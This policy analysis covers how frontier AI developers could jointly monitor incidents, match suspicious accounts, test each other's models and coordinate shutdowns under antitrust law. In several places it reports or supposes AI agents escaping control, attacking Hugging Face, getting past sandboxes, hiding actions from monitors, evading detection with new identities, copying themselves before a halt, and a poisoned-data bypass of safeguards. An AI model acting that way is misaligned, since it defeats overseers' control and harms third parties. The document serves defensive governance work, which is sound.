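Traces left at third parties are probably the best starting point for a pilot, because most of them identify machines rather than customers. In July, Hugging Face found an OpenAI server name. If OpenAI had registered its server names with a shared desk, the desk could have recognised that name within minutes of receiving it.

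Developers that pool incident counts need a common definition of an incident. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Parnes counted only about 30 disclosed cases across four developers. Developers would also need to share the number of agent runs, since incidents could rise simply because there are more agents. A total gives less confidentiality when few companies report. With three members, each can subtract its own count from the total and learn the combined count of its two rivals.

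During a pause, a developer's statement that its runs have stopped is weak evidence, even if the developer is honest. In July, OpenAI found another saved version of a model family several days after reporting that it had shut the family down. A data centre's records of computing use are a useful check, but they may not show what the computers were working on.

Some indicators contain no customer data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a security researcher who planted text in public code repositories, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safeguards. Other developers train on public code too, so whoever finds such a repository could send the others its address. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis center where frontier developers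 and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already lets members share the technical traces of an attack, but lists of suspicious accounts are much more sensitive because they reveal part of a company's customer list. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, names competitively sensitive information as one of the antitrust problems with cooperation between developers. He adds that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating, even if their fears are unfounded.

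### Matching two lists without showing them

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Developers could instead compare hashes of their entries, which works for GIFCT's database of terrorist videos but hides phone numbers poorly, because a rival can hash every phone number in the country and look for matches.

One common version of private set intersection prevents this by scrambling each entry twice, once with each developer's secret key:

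1. A and B agree on how to write their entries (email addresses in lower case, for instance), on a large prime number p, and on a public rule that turns each entry into a number h.
2. A chooses a secret number a. It raises each h on its list to the power a, divides by p, and sends B the remainders.
3. B raises each of these to the power of its own secret number b, again keeping the remainder, and returns them in the same order. It also raises the entries on its own list to the power b and sends those, in shuffled order.
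4. A raises B's entries to the power a. Since (h^a)^b equals (h^b)^a, an entry on both lists has now become the same number by two routes, and A can see which of its entries match.

As an example with small numbers, let p be 23, A's key a be 5 and B's key b be 7. Suppose both lists include an entry with h = 3. A sends 13, and B turns it into 9. B sends its own copy as 2, and A also turns that into 9, so the two match. If only B has an entry with h = 4, B sends it as 8 and A turns it into 16, which matches nothing. A would need B's key to get from 8 back to 4. With a prime as small as 23, A could find the key by trying every possibility, so real systems use far larger numbers.

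Each developer still learns how long the other's list is. If B shuffles the entries it returns in step 3, A learns how many match but not which, which is enough to decide whether further sharing is worthwhile. The method also creates no central database for a hacker to steal. Six members can run it separately in each pair, for a total of 15 comparisons.

This matching method has two weaknesses that better mathematics won't fix. It finds only exact matches, so it misses an agent that registers with a new email address and payment card at each developer. A member could also pad its list with the addresses of customers it wants to know about, so the institution would have to cap the length of the lists and check samples of the evidence behind the entries.

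### Why a second flag helps

Malicious accounts are so rare that even good monitoring can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose developer A has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. If A catches half of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand, it flags 50 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Only about 0.5% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

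Suppose B's monitoring is as accurate as A's, and the shared desk looks only at people whom both developers have flagged. B also flags half of the 50 malicious accounts that A flagged, or 25, and a thousandth of the 10,000 innocent ones, or about 10. About 71% of the joint flags are then correct, and a reviewer could get through all 35 in a day or two.

The price is that the desk catches 25 malicious accounts where A alone caught 50. The sum also assumes that every account holder uses both services and that the two developers make their errors independently. The table shows what happens without those assumptions, and what happens if both developers flag more freely:

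| Case | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| A and B, as above | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| Only a fifth of account holders use both services | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| B wrongly flags a tenth of A's false flags | 25 | 1,000 | 2.4% |
| Each catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% | 64 | 1,000 | 6% |

A smaller overlap leaves the accuracy unchanged if malicious and innocent people overlap equally, but the desk then catches five accounts out of 100. Shared errors do more damage. They could arise because both developers are suspicious of security researchers, whose requests look like an attacker's, or because both use similar software to judge conversations. If their errors were identical, the second flag would add nothing. Misses that both monitors share are even harder to notice, because those accounts never enter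 the pool.

The last row is the most encouraging because, with looser settings, the desk catches more malicious accounts than A did alone and reviews about a tenth as many people. But each developer would have to submit about 100,000 innocent customers for matching. Private set intersection would hide most of them, though about 1,000 would still be revealed to two companies. Members would need to treat a match as a reason to review an account, never as grounds for a ban, and delete the match if the review found nothing, so that one company's mistake doesn't affect how its rivals treat the customer.

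### Misuse spread over several providers

Someone who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and sends them to two developers' models may give neither developer a reason to flag anything. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) by pairing a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that refuses less often. The capable model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, the weaker model did the rest, and together they succeeded at harmful tasks far more often than either did alone. Those models are long out of date, but each developer still sees only the parts of a task that reach its own service.

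Later research has mostly studied the problem within a single company. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), Brown and colleagues built tests in which an attacker spreads a task over many requests, and they favour defences that take earlier requests into account instead of judging each one alone. Such a defence fails if the attacker splits the requests among three companies, unless the companies share their records of requests.

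To catch a divided task, a shared desk would have to match accounts and then compare their requests. Matching all accounts would tell each developer which of its customers also use a rival, which neither the customers nor the antitrust lawyers would accept. A workable compromise is probably to match only accounts that look slightly odd, as in the last row of the table. Even this would miss work done on downloaded models, like the weaker models in the 2024 experiment, because no developer has a record of it.

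### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Developers have more practice testing each other's models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models to allow the tests, and they exchanged results before publishing them in August.

On Anthropic's side, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, had a version of Claude play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude graded the answers, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. They found that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy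 (telling users what they want to hear).

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models obeyed an operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

This was a joint test of models, with no live accounts or escaped agents, so it can't show how often joint monitoring would detect anything. It is better evidence of how well one company can interpret another's systems. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with software tools in about 6% of Anthropic's transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had used a text format designed for Claude. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak test Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for them. Staff at a shared desk would make similar mistakes interpreting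 several companies' logs, which is a good reason to agree on a log format and practise with it.

OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and wanted more standardisation. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that such coordination between companies can expose blind spots but "demands substantial logistical investment", and they expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing the test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

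Anthropic revoked the special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A monitoring pool that also relied on goodwill could lose a member's data over a single dispute, so its members would need a contract with a notice period.

### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor can compare several developers without their sharing information with each other. In February and March 2026, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each participant received a private report and approved which of its confidential information METR could publish. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR ran another round from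 August to October. These rounds are the closest thing to a shared monitor so far, but they assess risk only periodically and could not warn developers of a new danger overnight.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see more. On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged to bring them into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the main argument for them: outsiders used to test a model just before its release, too late to catch the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

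In a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. The finding also matters for any joint system, because a developer can't share information about an action that its monitor never recorded.

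Anthropic was the first to act on the September pledge. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture is a questionable choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

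METR had access to Anthropic for its report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but noted that some of the findings behind its conclusions were redacted. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements the company signed with four assessors in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

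Many safety researchers say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo's team speaks to. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to give deeper access, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

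The restriction on conversations seems the most serious for incident work, since an assessor needs to hear about warnings like those OpenAI's staff saw in May. Staff may also be wary of talking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report on Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

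The terms have some merit. Apollo Research can tell the public what it was unable to check, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work and thinks the four were good picks, but insists that the work does not fulfil the pledge.

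According to Soni and Mehraj, companies worry most that assessors will carry secrets to a rival. METR is an obvious concern because it works at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also had security trouble this year, disclosing that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. In the summer pilot, OpenAI addressed the risk by having staff accompany the researchers and lending them computers that never left the building. This is sensible protection against leaks, but an assessor whose notes stay at OpenAI can't compare them with notes from Anthropic. A shared institution would need its own secure room and a short list of findings, such as traces of an escaped agent, that assessors may bring there.

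### Trials that nobody has published

No frontier developers have publicly reported matching accounts or agents' traces with each other. So outsiders don't know two things that the value of joint monitoring depends on: how many malicious users have accounts with two developers, and how often two monitors make the same mistake.

Two developers could easily measure the overlap between the accounts each banned over the past year by running a match that reveals only the number in common. If 300 out of 1,000 matched, a pool of accounts would be well worth building, but if only three matched, the desk should concentrate on traces from third parties. A low number might only mean that people register under a new identity each time, but the pool would miss them for the same reason.

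In a more demanding trial, testers would open accounts at several developers, with the companies' permission, and spread a harmless, marked task across them while observers timed how long it took anyone to connect the accounts. Some of the testers should be AI agents that know about the pool, since such an agent might use a different identity at each developer.

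## Models, precedents and law on coordinated shutdown

No group of frontier developers is known to have shut anything down together, so the evidence on coordinated shutdown comes from a published scheme, simple models, stock exchanges and competition law. The public debate in late 2026 was mostly about slowing the training of new models, which would do little about an agent already outside its developers' control.

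### Three things to stop

A joint shutdown could mean withdrawing a deployed model so that nobody can use it. In the example of the escaped agent, B and C would do this if the agent were using their models for its reasoning. Withdrawal takes minutes, and anyone with an account can check that the service is down. But it cuts off every legitimate customer, including hospitals and banks that have built the model into their work.

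A narrower step is to halt agents' access to tools, such as running code, opening web pages or making payments. If developers blocked those tools for a few hours, people could still chat with the models. This works well when the tools run on the developer's own machines, but badly against A's escaped agent, which runs on rented servers with its own software and needs only text from B. In September, OpenAI, acting alone, said it was pausing training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools.

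Pausing training stops developers from making more capable models. It helps in a live incident only if the agent involved is part of the training run. Otherwise, the benefit comes months later, as extra time to make the next model safe.

| Action | What it leaves running | How outsiders could check | Who bears the cost first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a deployed model | Stolen and downloaded copies | Try to use the service | All customers of that model |
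| Halting tools | Agents that bring their own software | Ask the service to do a harmless task | Customers with automated work |
| Pausing training | Every agent on a finished model | Inspect data centres or ask embedded evaluators | The developer, in lost time |

### The Coordinated Pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out a joint procedure, which Felstead summarises in his paper on antitrust. The procedure begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and deployment of similar models, and holds back related research. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar models. The developers then investigate, add safeguards and resume once they meet safety thresholds.

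The trigger is a test result, so the escape of A's agent would not count unless the members added escapes to the list. Members would also argue over the word "similar". If A's model fails a hacking test, B will point out that its own model has different training data and safeguards. Running the same test on B's model would settle the matter, but B would have to decide whether to stop while the test ran.

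Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Under voluntary pausing, developers make no commitment and face only public pressure to pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here because the companies have no agreement, but that also leaves each of them free to continue. Public pressure also works only if people know about the failed test, which the developer may prefer to keep quiet.

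In a pausing agreement, developers commit by contract to have a third party test their models, to notify each other of any failure, and to all pause when one occurs. They can enforce the contract, but Felstead considers the antitrust risk considerable. The contract could also discourage careful testing, since a company whose model failed would halt its rivals as well as itself, and they would resent it.

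With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate agreement with the same outside assessor, who tests every frontier model and tells all clients to pause if one fails. Felstead thinks a court might treat this as a joint restriction, because one company's failure holds back another's products even though the developers have no contract with each other. An independent auditor and tests that leave no room for discretion would help the companies' defence. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could act as the auditor if its members wanted it to. Its mistakes would then pause the whole industry, and it would depend for income on the companies it could tell to pause.

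A law requiring developers to pause would bind those that would never have joined a voluntary agreement, and companies that obeyed it would not violate antitrust law. But such a law would be difficult to pass, and legislators would have to define the tests for models that do not exist yet. A national law also would not reach a developer operating wholly abroad.

### Why each developer keeps going

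A two-player game explains why promises alone may not hold. Each developer chooses whether to pause or continue, and the numbers, which are illustrative, stand for everything the company gains or loses:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A −1, B −1 | A −4, B +2 |
| **A continues** | A +2, B −4 | A −3, B −3 |

If both companies pause, each loses some revenue. A company that pauses alone also loses customers to its rival and remains exposed to whatever the rival's model does. If both continue, both face the danger that the pause was meant to avert.

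If B pauses, A gets −1 by pausing and +2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −4 by pausing and −3 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and B has the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get −3 each, though they would get −1 each if both paused.

A penalty can change the result. Let *q* be the probability that others detect a company breaking the pause, and *F* the penalty if they do. When B pauses, A gets −1 from pausing and an average of 2 − *qF* from continuing. A therefore does better by pausing if *qF* is greater than 3, and is indifferent if *qF* equals 3.

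| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that sustains the pause |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |

If a developer agrees to withdraw a service but keeps it running, rivals will almost certainly find out, because they can try to log in. A training run inside a private data centre is much easier to hide, so deterring violations of a training pause takes either a far larger penalty or far better monitoring.

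A weak penalty might lead only one company to pause. Suppose *qF* is 2 and applies to anyone who continues. If B pauses, A gets 0 by continuing and −1 by pausing, so it still continues. If B continues, A gets −5 by continuing and −4 by pausing, so it pauses. Each company now wants to do the opposite of the other, and the more cautious one will probably pause alone and end up worse off than the other.

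A pause can hold without a penalty if the companies face the same choice repeatedly and a company that breaks one pause can expect its rival never to pause again. A company that breaks the pause then gets +2 once and −3 in every later round, instead of −1 in every round. With these payoffs, the pause holds if the chance of another round is at least 60% each time. A developer that expects to win the race outright with its next model would put that chance much lower.

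The payoffs also depend on how long the halt lasts. Few customers would change supplier over a six-hour outage, and a company that kept its service running would help the agent. If continuing alone earned −2 instead of +2, A would pause if it was confident that B would too, but continue if it expected B to continue. The companies would then need reassurance more than punishment, and a duty officer could provide it by confirming over the phone that both services were down. An agreement to halt a service in an emergency is therefore much easier to keep than an agreement to pause training, although the two often go by the same name.

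### The cost of false alarms

A joint halt can be a mistake even when every developer complies with it. Suppose five developers agree to stop whenever any one of them reports a trigger, and each has an independent 2% chance per month of reporting a false one. The chance that none of them reports a false trigger is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, in a month and 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, in a year. The chance of at least one needless joint halt in a year is therefore about 70%, and members would probably leave the agreement after the second.

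Requiring triggers from two developers in the same month makes a false shutdown much less likely. If each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of a false trigger in a given month, the chance of exactly one false trigger that month is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or about 9.2%. The chance of two or more is 0.38%, or about 4.5% over a year.

These calculations assume that false triggers are independent across developers and months. But developers sometimes share a supplier, as Meta and Google did with Irregular. If a fault in shared test software had a 0.5% chance each month of setting off false triggers at two or more developers at once, the yearly risk under the two-trigger rule would rise from 4.5% to about 10%.

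The two-trigger rule also misses real emergencies. Suppose each of the five has a 30% chance of noticing a real one in time, again independently. The table compares three rules. Under the third, a reviewer at the shared desk checks each trigger before anyone halts, and rejects nine in ten false triggers and one in ten real ones.

| Rule | Yearly chance of a needless halt | Chance of halting in a real emergency |
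|---|---|---|
| Any one trigger | 70% | 83% |
| Two triggers in the same month | 4.5% | 47% |
| Any one trigger, confirmed by a reviewer | 11% | 79% |

On these numbers, the best rule requires one trigger and a good reviewer. The incidents of 2026 also support this rule, because the attack on Hugging Face came from a single developer's agents and might never have produced a second trigger. The reviewer would need to be available when the trigger occurs and able to read the developer's logs, so even this modest rule requires some standing capacity.

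### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have the longest experience of halting trading by competing firms under rules fixed in advance. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading across the market when prices fall too far. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3.25pm, and again if the fall reaches 13% before then. If the fall reaches 20% at any time, the market closes for the day.

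The 7% breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. Each time the market reopened after 15 minutes, and it never reached the 13% threshold. On the 12th and the 16th, prices kept falling after trading resumed. The breakers operated as designed, but nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without them.

China's experience with market circuit breakers was much worse. Its breaker took effect at the start of January 2016 and was set to halt trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

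The usual explanation is a "magnet effect", in which investors who saw a halt coming rushed to sell before it locked them in, which brought the halt closer. The two thresholds were also so close together that the first halt served as a warning to sell. The magnet effect may not have been the main cause, since Chinese shares were already falling amid worries about the economy and the currency.

An AI trigger could have the same effect. Developers who knew that a joint training pause was likely next week could hurry to finish their runs this week. Customers who expected an outage might start all their automated jobs at once. A capable agent that knew the threshold might keep its behaviour just below it, or copy itself elsewhere before anyone reached it. Members could reduce this danger by publishing the general rule but keeping the exact signals, such as decoy passwords, secret. They could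 also leave a wide gap between the mildest action and the most drastic.

Stock-market circuit breakers work partly because the trigger is a number that everyone can see, so nobody has to make a judgement or take the blame. AI has no equivalent number. An agent leaving its sandbox is a reasonable trigger, but an engineer has to establish that it has left. US circuit breakers also apply to every exchange at once and are backed by a regulator, whereas an escaped agent could move to a model whose developer never joined the shutdown scheme.

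A 15-minute halt ends automatically, a feature that would transfer easily to AI. Under Coordinated Pausing, developers resume only after meeting safety thresholds, but an emergency halt of AI services could expire after six hours unless the duty officer renewed it. This would make false alarms less disruptive and perhaps persuade more companies to sign.

### Separate pauses and shared appeals

In July 2026, senior employees at several leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to support a global effort to slow the automated development of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which is the same pressure developers face in the pause game.

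Companies nevertheless paused work on their own. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, slowed its wider development and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The company said the training pause lasted two weeks. It paused training again in late September after its agents got past another sandbox.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the industry to slow down deliberately. He pledged to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic and called for developers in democratic countries to agree on checkpoints, under which a model with a given capability would have to pass certain safety tests before anyone developed it further. Holland & Knight add that the limits could cover computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei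 also wanted an international agreement that included authoritarian governments and provided for inspections.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considered a complete stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

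These lone pauses do not fit the game's payoff of −4 for pausing alone very well. Perhaps pausing alone hurts a company less than that when customers and staff value caution, or the companies had safety problems they needed to fix anyway. The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the shares were joining MSCI's global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The company had also released new models on 9 November, so it had something to sell while it waited.

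Tech Trenches makes a more serious objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. That would put the chance of detection near zero. One partial check is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law may therefore substitute slightly for a shared monitor, at least for listed companies. Embedded evaluators could provide a stronger check if their contracts let them confirm the dates.

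Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer and to let the government block training or releases. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold. In terms of the game, both companies were asking someone else to impose the penalty. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which carries an Axios report, notes that the United States had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay.

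The Paris declaration of 9 November is the closest precedent for a coordinated shutdown. Its signatories promised off switches and early-warning systems, which a joint halt would need. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the list of signatories published by Canada's prime minister includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. The United States is not on the list either, although cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, so the declaration does not change the incentives.

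### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and announced an AI task force instead. Jensen Huang, who had opposed the federal plan for a standards body, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that a long training pause would leave idle.

According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg thinks developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. He distinguishes giving up on better cars from refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. This is a good argument for each company holding back its own unsafe models, as Meta has done, but it is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. The payroll company in the example never bought anything from A, and A's customers might not care what A's agent did to it.

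David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large developers with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of testing and audits, while the many companies with small custom models cannot. A high capability threshold would exempt most of those companies, so his objection is mainly to where legislators set the threshold. It hardly applies to an emergency halt, which places little burden on a company that is never asked to stop.

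Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that Amodei asks for too little. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is far too short for that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the lead. His argument adds a third player to the game, a developer in another country. A penalty that binds A and B doesn't affect this developer, whose gain from continuing grows when both of them stop. This could matter a lot over six weeks or six months, but it hardly matters over six hours.

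### What antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal for companies to agree to restrain trade. A single company may stop any of its own activities, but an agreement among rivals to stop together can create legal risk, even if they have a good reason.

Courts treat some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal in themselves (*per se*), without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Which approach applies may decide whether a joint pause is legal. Holland & Knight warn that a bare agreement to develop more slowly could count as an output restriction, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it lawful.

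In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. One expert contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition at all.

The wording and purpose of an agreement also matter. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown, when they could have announced joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is less concerned. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law already protects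 restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. According to The Korea Times, their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for rules.

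The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to infer one merely because the few large companies in a market behave alike, and the pauses of 2026 happened at different times and for different stated reasons. A signed shutdown agreement would remove this defence because it would prove that the companies had agreed. For a shared institution, the commitments and penalties that make a pause credible in the game also make it legally risky. A voluntary pause is legally safe because it does not commit any company to taking part.

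An agreement can also do harm if it limits how much its members do for safety. Carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology agreed to do no more than the law required, and European regulators fined them about $1 billion for it. A shutdown agreement should therefore leave every member free to stop earlier or for longer than it requires.

### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and members who notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks the act probably covers joint testing and shared benchmarks. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide a product or service, which clearly includes a joint withdrawal of B's and C's models.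 Felstead thinks pauses in development may also fall outside the act's protection. He proposes an exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

The act also extends the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. The planned standards authority might qualify when it sets rules on testing. Felstead suggests examining whether a mutual auditor could also count as a standards body. An order to halt a service is probably not a standard.

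The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is more promising in an emergency. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or give "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation" of them. An agent breaking into a payroll company is a cyber threat, whoever built it. If A asked B to close the agent's account, B's help would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a complete withdrawal of B's model, and even less clear whether it would cover a training pause. An agent that made unauthorised payments without hacking anything might not be covered. The act originally expired in September 2025, after which Congress renewed it for short periods, so lawyers would need to check that it was in force.

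The Justice Department and the FTC, which share enforcement of federal antitrust law, also said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

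| Joint action | Antitrust risk | Best available protection |
|---|---|---|
| Warning C about an agent's methods | Low | The 2015 act and the 2014 statement |
| Closing the agent's accounts at B and C | Fairly low | The 2015 act's words on assistance |
| Halting tools or whole services for hours | Uncertain | The argument that the halt serves a legitimate joint response |
| Pausing training for months | High | A law that requires the pause |

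The ratings are rough, because no court appears to have ruled on any of these actions by AI developers.

### What a review letter could do

Companies can ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a plan before they carry it out. In a business review letter, the department may say that it does not intend to challenge the plan, say that it will sue, or decline to state its position. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided asking because they fear the department would decline, which would leave them more uncertain and might draw an investigation.

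A shutdown agreement would suit this procedure better than a general slowdown would, because the members could specify its terms exactly. They could list the triggers, cap each halt at a few hours, name the person who declares a halt, and ban any exchange of prices or release plans. They would need to apply well before an emergency.

The authorities seem willing to read such a request, but they do not want to grant an exemption. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has suggested that existing law has room for cooperation on safety and that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". His department is reportedly considering new guidance. In December 2024, the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so developers now have less official advice than companies had for most of the past quarter-century.

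FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is more hostile. In September he said, as his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* instead describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

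Most outside experts also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought existing law could distinguish real safety work from a cartel, though many wanted official guidance, and several suggested a business review letter. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

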